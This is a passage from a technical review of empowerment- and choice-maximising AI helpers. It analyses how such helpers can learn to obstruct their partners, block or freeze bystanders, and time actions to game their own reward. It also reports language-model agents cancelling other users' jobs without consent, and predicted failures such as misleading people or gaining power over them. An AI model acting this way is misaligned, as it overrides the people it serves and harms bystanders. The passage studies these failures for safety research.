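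Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' empowerment method in both grids at several horizons. The helper opened the door at horizons 2 to 5 and left the corridor free at horizons 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at horizon 2. The model above would predict trouble at intermediate horizons, but it does not explain why this helper left the corridor free at horizon 1. The method's count mixes the two agents' influence, as Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected, which may explain the difference.

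### Keeping options and using them

The dead end is an example of the conflict between keeping options and using them. A traveller who boards a train gives up every other train on the platform. This looks like a large loss of choice over the next minute, but it may be a gain over a day, since the traveller can change trains at a junction and reach more towns than before. For this kind of conflict, the right correction is to measure choice over a longer horizon, because the loss is temporary and the longer horizon includes the recovery.

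Immediate choice cannot be corrected this way, because its horizon is always one step. It also falls when the partner is sure of its next move, even if it has plenty of room. Take the partner from an earlier section that favours one of five actions 90% of the time and has 0.67 bits of immediate choice. Suppose it makes four such moves before it finishes with the apple, and afterwards has no preference among its actions, which gives it 2.32 bits. With a discount factor of 0.7, a helper that stands aside earns

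$$0.67\times(1+0.7+0.7^2+0.7^3) + 2.32\times\frac{0.7^4}{0.3} \approx 3.6$$

How much the helper earns by blocking its partner depends on how the partner responds. If the partner gives up at once and wanders, its policy has 2.32 bits of entropy at every step and the helper earns 7.7. If the partner keeps pushing towards the apple, the entropy stays at 0.67 bits and the helper earns 2.2. A helper that maximised immediate choice would therefore do best to block a partner that gives up easily and make way for one that persists.

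The foraging partner probably kept waiting beside the apple until the helper came. A person would be less predictable. Someone who stopped waiting for an unhelpful machine and wandered off aimlessly would raise the machine's reward.

### One-way steps and final goals

A long horizon solves the dead-end problem because the partner can walk back out of the corridor. Suppose instead that a one-way turnstile guards the entrance to each of the three corridor cells, so that the partner can never step back. With a horizon that covers the whole grid, the partner can reach 20 cells before it enters, then three, two and finally one. At a discount factor of 0.7, standing aside is worth

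$$20 + 0.7\times 3 + 0.7^2\times 2 + 0.7^3\times\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 24.2$$

whereas blocking is still worth 56.7. With a one-step horizon, the same turnstiles would give totals of 8.5 and 16.7. The longer horizon thus widens the gap from about 8 to more than 32, since the measure now includes the whole room that the partner can no longer reach. Blocking pays at any discount factor above about 0.17.

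The helper could do even better by staying clear of the corridor most of the time and stepping into the entrance only when the partner arrived. The partner's count would then be 20 on most steps and 17 on a few. This works because the table method computes choice as if the helper would stay where it is, so the corridor counts as open whenever the helper is elsewhere, even though the partner never gets through.

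Goals that end the episode create a similar incentive. Suppose there are no turnstiles, but the episode finishes when the partner eats the apple and the helper earns nothing afterwards. The partner's count is 20 throughout, and the helper collects it for only four steps:

$$20\times(1+0.7+0.7^2+0.7^3) \approx 50.7$$

This is again less than 56.7, so blocking pays even though the horizon covers the whole grid. In general, if the episode would otherwise last $k$ more steps, the helper gains by blocking whenever

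$$\gamma^{k} > 1 - \frac{17}{20} = 0.15$$

The condition holds when the partner would finish within five steps at a discount factor of 0.7, and within 188 steps at 0.99. A far-sighted helper therefore has more reason to obstruct its partner, because it gives more weight to the choices lost when the episode ends.

A designer could remove this incentive by crediting the helper at the end of an episode with the reward for choice it would have received had the partner carried on. In the example, standing aside would then be worth 66.7. But accidents also end episodes, so if every ending earned this credit, the helper would lose nothing when its partner fell off a ledge. To credit the apple but not the fall, the designer would have to tell the helper which endings are good, and the method was meant to work without such information about the partner's goal.

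### Tuning without seeing the reward

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest tuning the horizon and the discount factor. This works in their grids, where a horizon of 12 passed both tests. But it is unclear how a designer would find the right values when nobody can observe the partner's reward.

A designer can tune the helper in a practice environment where the reward is known, but the two grids show how badly this can go. At a horizon of one step, a designer who had only the door grid would pick a discount factor of 0.7, the value that led the helper to block the corridor. With Du and colleagues' method, four horizons work in the door grid, but three of them fail in the dead end. Practice environments therefore need to include cases where the helper does best by keeping out of the way. Otherwise the designer would have no warning that the helper might block its partner.

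Du and colleagues had the same problem with the weight on their empowerment bonus, since too high a weight made the copilot hover. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001 because it gave the most successful landings. They could fairly use landings to choose the weight because the copilot's reward already depended on landing at the right place. A helper that is supposed to know nothing about the goal has no such score for choosing a weight, and the range they searched suggests that a guessed weight could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

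A partner that keeps walking into the helper probably wants to get past, and a human partner can complain. Either signal would let a designer reject bad settings without learning the full reward. However, both would miss people who gave up quietly, and a helper that maximises immediate choice has the strongest incentive to obstruct those people.

The drawback of a long horizon is that the helper has to predict further ahead. In a large environment, even the longest practical horizon may not cover everything.

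*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a single parameter to set both how far ahead the future state lies and how much weight the helper gives to later steps. This prevents one of the bad combinations, a one-step horizon with a high discount factor. The method's bound on average reward also assumes that the parameter is close to 1. A value that high should help with corridors that the partner can leave again, but it does not help with turnstiles, because a person who has passed through one has less influence over the future from then on, whatever the parameter's value.

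### Constraining choice instead of maximising it

The second suggestion from Franzmeyer and colleagues is to place a constraint on the partner's choice instead of maximising it. The helper then gains nothing by continuing to increase that choice, so it has less reason to interfere, though this depends largely on the form of the constraint.

Requiring a fixed minimum number of options can still make the helper block its partner. Suppose the helper must always leave the partner at least three options for its next step. The partner has only two at the end of the dead-end corridor, so the helper can meet the requirement only by keeping the partner away from the apple.

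A better form compares how many options the partner has with how many it would have without the helper. At the end of the corridor the partner has two options whether or not the helper is there, so the helper is not at fault. At a blocked entrance the partner has four options with the helper there and five without, so the helper must move. This version also works with turnstiles and with goals that end the episode, because the partner's own decisions lower both numbers equally.

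Such a constraint prevents harm, but a helper can satisfy it without helping. The door would be shut if there were no helper, so a helper that never touches the switch meets the constraint. A designer could combine the two ideas by having the helper maximise the partner's choice without ever reducing it below what the partner would have alone. That would remove the incentive to stand in the corridor. The helper could still hold the door open while the partner was some way off and step off the switch just before the partner arrived, since the door would have been shut without the helper. A helper that maximised choice would have a reason to do this if going through the door used up the partner's options.

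Constraints of this kind resemble impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much relative to a baseline. Heitzig and Potham point out that two well-known impact measures capture what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what people can do. A helper would have to apply the same idea to its partner, which would require a model of how the partner would fare without the helper.

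### Would measuring capability help?

Heitzig and Potham's capability measure addresses two of the problems. Capability for a goal equals 1 once the person has attained it, so attaining a goal never counts as a loss of capability. The calculation also uses the robot's actual policy to predict whether the person would succeed. A robot that always stepped into the corridor entrance at the last moment would therefore reduce the person's capability for every goal beyond it to zero, and would get no credit for leaving the corridor open the rest of the time.

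Some of the conflict remains, because the robot's objective covers the person's power at all later times, and someone who has used an option may have less power afterwards. Suppose a person stands in a lobby with four rooms around it, each one step away behind a door that locks for good after anyone enters. The possible goals are to be in one of the four rooms or in the lobby. Let both discount factors be 0.9 and the exponent $\zeta$ be 2. With a single person, and the other exponents in the 2026 objective set to 1 for simplicity, the robot minimises the discounted sum of a penalty:

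$$\frac{1}{\sum_g C(s,g)^2}$$

If the robot never interferes, the person's capability is 0.9 for each room and 1 for the lobby, so the penalty in the lobby is $1/(4\times 0.81+1) \approx 0.24$. Once the person is in a room, only one goal is attainable and the penalty is 1 at every step. For a person who keeps trying to enter a room, the totals are as follows:

| Robot's policy | Penalty per step in the lobby | Discounted total |
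|---|---|---|
| Never interferes | 0.24 | 9.2 |
| Blocks nine attempts in ten at random | 0.53 | 7.5 |
| Always blocks | 1 | 10 |

A robot that always blocks does worst, which is an improvement on discrete choice, where permanent blocking won easily. But the best total, which is the lowest, goes to the robot that lets the person through only one time in ten. It leaves the person a fair chance of attaining each goal and delays the moment when they commit to one. This calculation is again a simplification, since Heitzig and Potham's robot favours better actions without always taking the best one, and the balance could be different with many people or renewable options. Still, the result suggests that measuring goals instead of states is not enough on its own to make a helper favour a final decision.

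The sign of the helper's reward partly determines whether it seeks or avoids the end of an episode. Discrete choice is always positive, so the helper gets more reward by prolonging the episode. In the 2025 version of the power measure, Heitzig and Potham make the reward negative at every step and closer to zero when people have more power, so each extra step lowers the helper's total. If the reward is zero after the episode ends, the helper has no reason to prolong it, but may have a reason to hurry people towards an ending they did not choose.

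### Combining choice with goal inference

Du and colleagues propose a hybrid of empowerment and goal inference. Their goal-inferring helper got stuck after putting a block on the person's true goal. Switching to empowerment then would solve the problem, since moving the block would give the person more places to go.

The dead end suggests a switch in the opposite direction. A hybrid helper might maximise its partner's choice while the partner's aim is unclear, then defer to the partner once it is plainly trying to do something in particular. A partner waiting at the entrance of a blocked corridor gives good evidence that it wants something inside, and a helper that used this evidence would step aside even if that reduced the partner's choice. The helper would not need to identify the exact goal, only to recognise that the partner wants to go in, whether for the apple or for some other reason.

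Du and colleagues left this hybrid to future work. The hard part is deciding when to switch. A helper that switches too early can commit to the wrong goal, and one that switches too late can hold the partner back just as it is about to succeed.

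## Effects on agents who are not being helped

A helper that moves out of its partner's way may block another agent. The grids described so far held only a helper and its partner, except in tag, which also had pursuers whose options the helpers reduced on purpose. Offices, hospitals and streets also contain bystanders who need the same floor space, meeting rooms or budget as the partner, but whom the helper is not trained to help.

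Suppose a box shuts the partner into a single cell, and a bystander has a room of eight cells next door. The helper can push the box into an unused corner or into the bystander's room, which would leave the bystander only three cells. Either move raises the partner's discrete choice from one to eight, so the helper gets the same reward and has no reason to prefer the corner. If the corner is a few steps further away, discounting makes the helper prefer the bystander's room.

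Options do not always conflict in this way. An open door, for example, can be used by everyone. *Empowerment – an Introduction* describes some situations that resemble zero-sum games, where one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others where agents that each pursue their own empowerment all end up with plenty of it. But a bystander can reduce the partner's control just by acting. Its actions then work like the interference in the method of Shah and colleagues, and a helper could restore the lost control by stopping the bystander from acting.

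### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's situation under the trained helper with its situation under a reference helper in the same environment. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment when the helper follows policy $\pi$. Bystander disempowerment is then

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{reference}}) - J_B(\pi_{\text{trained}})$$

A positive value means that the trained helper has left the bystander with less influence than the reference helper would have.

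Because the measure adds up losses over time, a small lasting obstacle can count for more than a brief but total one. The experiments use episodes of 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. With these values, a box that leaves the bystander with 1 bit less from the tenth step onwards adds about 30 bits to $D_B$. Holding the bystander still for four steps, when it would otherwise have had 2 bits, adds just under 8.

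Whether a helper disempowers a bystander also depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the bystander's total is 100 bits beside a helper that does nothing, 80 beside one that moves at random and 90 beside the trained one. The trained helper disempowers the bystander by 10 bits relative to the idle helper, but empowers it by 10 relative to the random one. Yang and colleagues used a random helper as the reference in their experiments. This is a natural choice for measuring what training changes, but someone deciding whether to allow a robot into a building would probably want to compare it with no robot.

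### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of small simulated environments, called Disempower-Grid, to find out how often such losses occur. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a partner, a bystander and a helper. The partner and the bystander each follow a route planner to a goal cell. Each time one of them reaches its goal, it earns a reward of 1 and gets a new goal elsewhere, so an obstacle can keep hindering it after the first goal. Neither one's reward depends on the other's.

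In some settings the helper has a body and must stand beside a box to move it, while in others it has no body and can move any box from a distance. Some settings also let it freeze the bystander.

Yang and colleagues measure empowerment with the three-step estimator described earlier. The estimator moves every agent at random, including the helper, so the result depends on where the boxes and agents are but not on what the trained helper would do next. A helper that stood in a corridor and always stepped aside for the bystander would still count as an obstacle.

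Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and tested two kinds of helper. One maximised the partner's empowerment. The other was a goal-inferring helper that tried to make the partner more likely to reach its goal, although its observations included that goal. In the four settings, the empowerment-maximising helper disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts. The corresponding rates for the goal-inferring helper were 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%. (The caption of the results table refers to the user, but the figures are for the bystander.)

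The goal-inferring helper did harm more often in every setting, by only 5 or 6 percentage points in two of them but by 27 in the third and 69 in the fourth. This counts against the idea that bystanders are harmed because the helper is uncertain about its partner's goal. A helper that aims at a particular goal has no more incentive to avoid harming bystanders, and it may gain more by clearing them out of the way.

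The rates are hard to interpret on their own because Yang and colleagues report neither the size of the losses nor a minimum loss that counted. If any loss counts, as the definition implies, sampling error alone would make a helper with no effect on the bystander appear to disempower it in about half the layouts. Sampling error might therefore explain much of a 43% rate, but it could hardly produce a rate of 96%.

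The layouts also make conflict more likely. The generator starts the partner in a cell with few exits and puts boxes around it, so the helper has to move a box to help. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander starts with a clear route that the helper can block. A grid of 25 cells leaves few places to put a box where it obstructs nobody. The rates therefore apply to cramped spaces with a trapped partner and may be much lower elsewhere.

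### How the bystander loses out

The first version of the study, from November 2025, examined the helpers' behavior in four hand-designed cases. The trouble usually came from a hallway wide enough for only one agent.

- **A box left in the way.** A helper that could push and pull boxes freed the partner by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the partner just as much by moving aside, and it never pulled the box back.
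- **A push that the helper cannot undo.** A helper that could only push was less useful to the partner but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree.
- **Boxes moved from a distance.** A helper without a body could not block anyone by standing in the way, but it still blocked the bystander with boxes.
- **Freezing.** A helper that could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time did so more and more often as training went on.

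In the second case, restricting the helper's abilities reduced the help more than the harm, which is a reason against using such restrictions as a safety measure.

All four effects occurred with each of the four goal-independent objectives that Yang and colleagues tried, which covered the partner's choice as well as its empowerment. Yang and colleagues also tested 110 versions of the first case, varying the positions of the goals and of a key that agents had to collect first. The empowerment-maximising helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway stopped the helper from pushing the box there.

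A helper can learn to freeze a bystander without any hostile aim, because a bystander that cannot move cannot wander into the partner's path. For a helper rewarded when the partner reaches a particular goal, almost any freeze that keeps the route clear is worthwhile, which would explain why goal-inferring helpers freeze bystanders so readily. A helper that maximises empowerment has a weaker reason to do so. Freezing removes some interference, but a bystander frozen in a doorway also blocks the partner from part of the grid for four steps.

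The bystander has no effective empowerment during the four steps it is frozen, because the estimator scores only the bystander's first move and that move has no effect.

### A theorem about trade-offs

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander is disempowered. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference helper, it raises the partner's expected future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Let $\eta$ be the discounted number of extra trade-offs the trained helper makes, and let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander gains from everything else the helper does. The condition is $\eta\delta > \epsilon$. For example, if $\eta = 10$ and $\delta = 0.2$ bits, the bystander is disempowered when $\epsilon$ is less than 2 bits.

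The theorem's conclusion that the bystander loses overall follows directly from the assumption that its gains elsewhere are smaller than its losses. The partner's gain does not enter the calculation, so the theorem does not explain why a helper that maximises the partner's empowerment would choose such trade-offs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a passage that the helper can open or close, and the experiments provide the evidence that trained helpers exploit such passages.

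The sum can also count the same loss more than once, because each local loss already includes future losses. Suppose the helper is going to close a door at step 5, which will lose the bystander 1 bit. Its actions at steps 1 to 4 lead there, so each of them also has a loss of about 1 bit. If all five actions count as trade-offs, their losses add up to about 5 bits, although the bystander loses only 1. For the comparison to be valid, $\epsilon$ has to cover this double counting as well as any real gains, which brings the assumption even closer to the conclusion.

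### Rewarding the helper for both

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the helper's reward. Yang and colleagues call this plain sum "joint empowerment", but van der Heiden and colleagues introduced a different measure under that name.

They tested it in the 106 layouts where the ordinary helper had disempowered the bystander. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts. (An appendix to the first version counts a rise in 51 of the 106, or 48%.) The rise was small, at 2.08% above the level with a random helper. In the other layouts, the bystander's empowerment was 0.59% below that level, which was not a significant difference.

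The bystander also earned significantly more reward than with the ordinary helper, but the partner earned significantly less. In the one layout for which Yang and colleagues give a direct comparison, both still did better than with a random helper, so the remedy reduced the help without making it worthless. Whether the partner's loss is acceptable depends on whose interests the helper should serve, a question they do not answer.

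To compute the joint reward, the helper must estimate every bystander's empowerment, which requires knowing what actions each can take. That is plausible for one bystander in a grid, but much less so in a station. In a plain sum, a one-bit gain for someone with plenty of empowerment also fully offsets a one-bit loss for someone with almost none.

### Combining power with an aversion to inequality

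Heitzig and Potham designed their objective for a robot that serves a whole population, so every bystander is also someone it should help. They start from each person's individual power $I_h$, the measure based on attainable goals, and combine the values as follows:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$, which must be positive, sets the aversion to inequality. Each person adds a penalty that shrinks toward zero as their power grows, so the people with the least power dominate the sum.

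In the example of the box, let every cell be a goal and ignore discounting, so that a competent person with $k$ cells within reach has $\log_2 k$ bits. With $\xi = 1$, the helper's options compare as follows:

| What the helper does with the box | Partner's power | Bystander's power | Plain sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it where it is | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Pushes it into the bystander's room | 3 | 1.58 | 4.58 | 1.13 |
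| Pushes it into the corner | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Under either way of combining power, the helper prefers the corner, whereas a helper that maximises only the partner's options has no reason to prefer it. If the corner is not available, the helper accepts the bystander's loss in both cases, because the partner starts so much worse off.

The plain sum and $P$ disagree when the partner already has plenty of power. Suppose the partner and the bystander each have 3 bits, and the helper can raise the partner to 6 by reducing the bystander to 1. The plain sum rises from 6 to 7, but $P$ falls from 2 to 0.96. Even unlimited power for the partner would raise $P$ only to 1, so under $P$ no gain for the partner can make up for the bystander's loss.

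Heitzig and Potham give a precise condition for this kind of protection. If $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$, no increase in the power of $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking a person's last bit, the choice between two options. Setting $\xi = 1$ protects a person against one other but not against two, because raising two people from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits each outweighs the loss. Protection against 1,000 others requires a $\xi$ of about 10.

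A value that high makes the robot focus almost entirely on whoever has the least power. This may suit a public service, but a personal assistant would help the least powerful person nearby instead of its owner. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way of giving everyone minimal rights.

A robot with this objective is expected to divide resources equally in most cases, and to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others. It would favour an unequal split if power grew steeply enough with resources, as with a car, since half a car is of no use to anyone.

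They also name effects that the objective would not rule out:

- The robot might take power from some people to give it to others, whenever this raised the total as $P$ measures it.
- It might mislead people about how others will behave, if correct beliefs would make everyone less able to attain their goals.
- It might become more powerful than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use.

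These are predictions from the formulas and simple models. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment had only one human, so it did not test how the robot would treat several. Their analysis also leaves out how people affect each other's power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues restrict their results to one robot and one human.

For a helper with a single partner, Heitzig and Potham suggest using the combined measure as a constraint. The helper may assist its partner in any way that does not lower expected long-term human power below the level it would have if power stayed distributed as it is today. The helper can then still serve one person, but the constraint protects total power, not each bystander's. In the box example, pushing the box into the bystander's room raises $P$, so the constraint would permit it even when the corner is free. A separate constraint for each person would forbid that push,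 but it would also forbid it when the corner was unavailable, leaving the partner trapped.

The measure also penalizes taking turns. If two people share a narrow corridor and one must wait while the other passes, their power is unequal at every moment, so $P$ is low throughout. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before comparing people, so two people who waited equally often would have roughly equal power. They preferred the first version partly because its value at each moment can serve as a reward for training.

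### Bystanders who respond

The bystanders in Disempower-Grid follow fixed policies. They can plan a route around a box, but they cannot learn to avoid the helper, complain to its owner or demand that it put the box back. Yang and colleagues used fixed policies to show that disempowerment does not depend on strategic behaviour. Among people, the loss of options could be smaller or larger than among these bystanders. People might recover some options by adapting, or lose more by giving up on a shared space altogether.

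A bystander may also have a helper of its own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied language-model agents that each acted for a different user but drew on a shared resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The agents followed written requests and did not maximise anyone's choice or empowerment, so the study concerns the wider problem of agents loyal to different users.

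In one environment, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, Claude Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never.

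Episodes with such interference usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. A group score can therefore improve while individual users lose work they had asked for, so bystanders' losses need to be measured separately.

Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. For this remedy to work, someone must be able to compare how important different users' jobs are. The users' messages in this environment mentioned deadlines and consequences, but a helper that only counts reachable states has no such information about its partner or anyone else.
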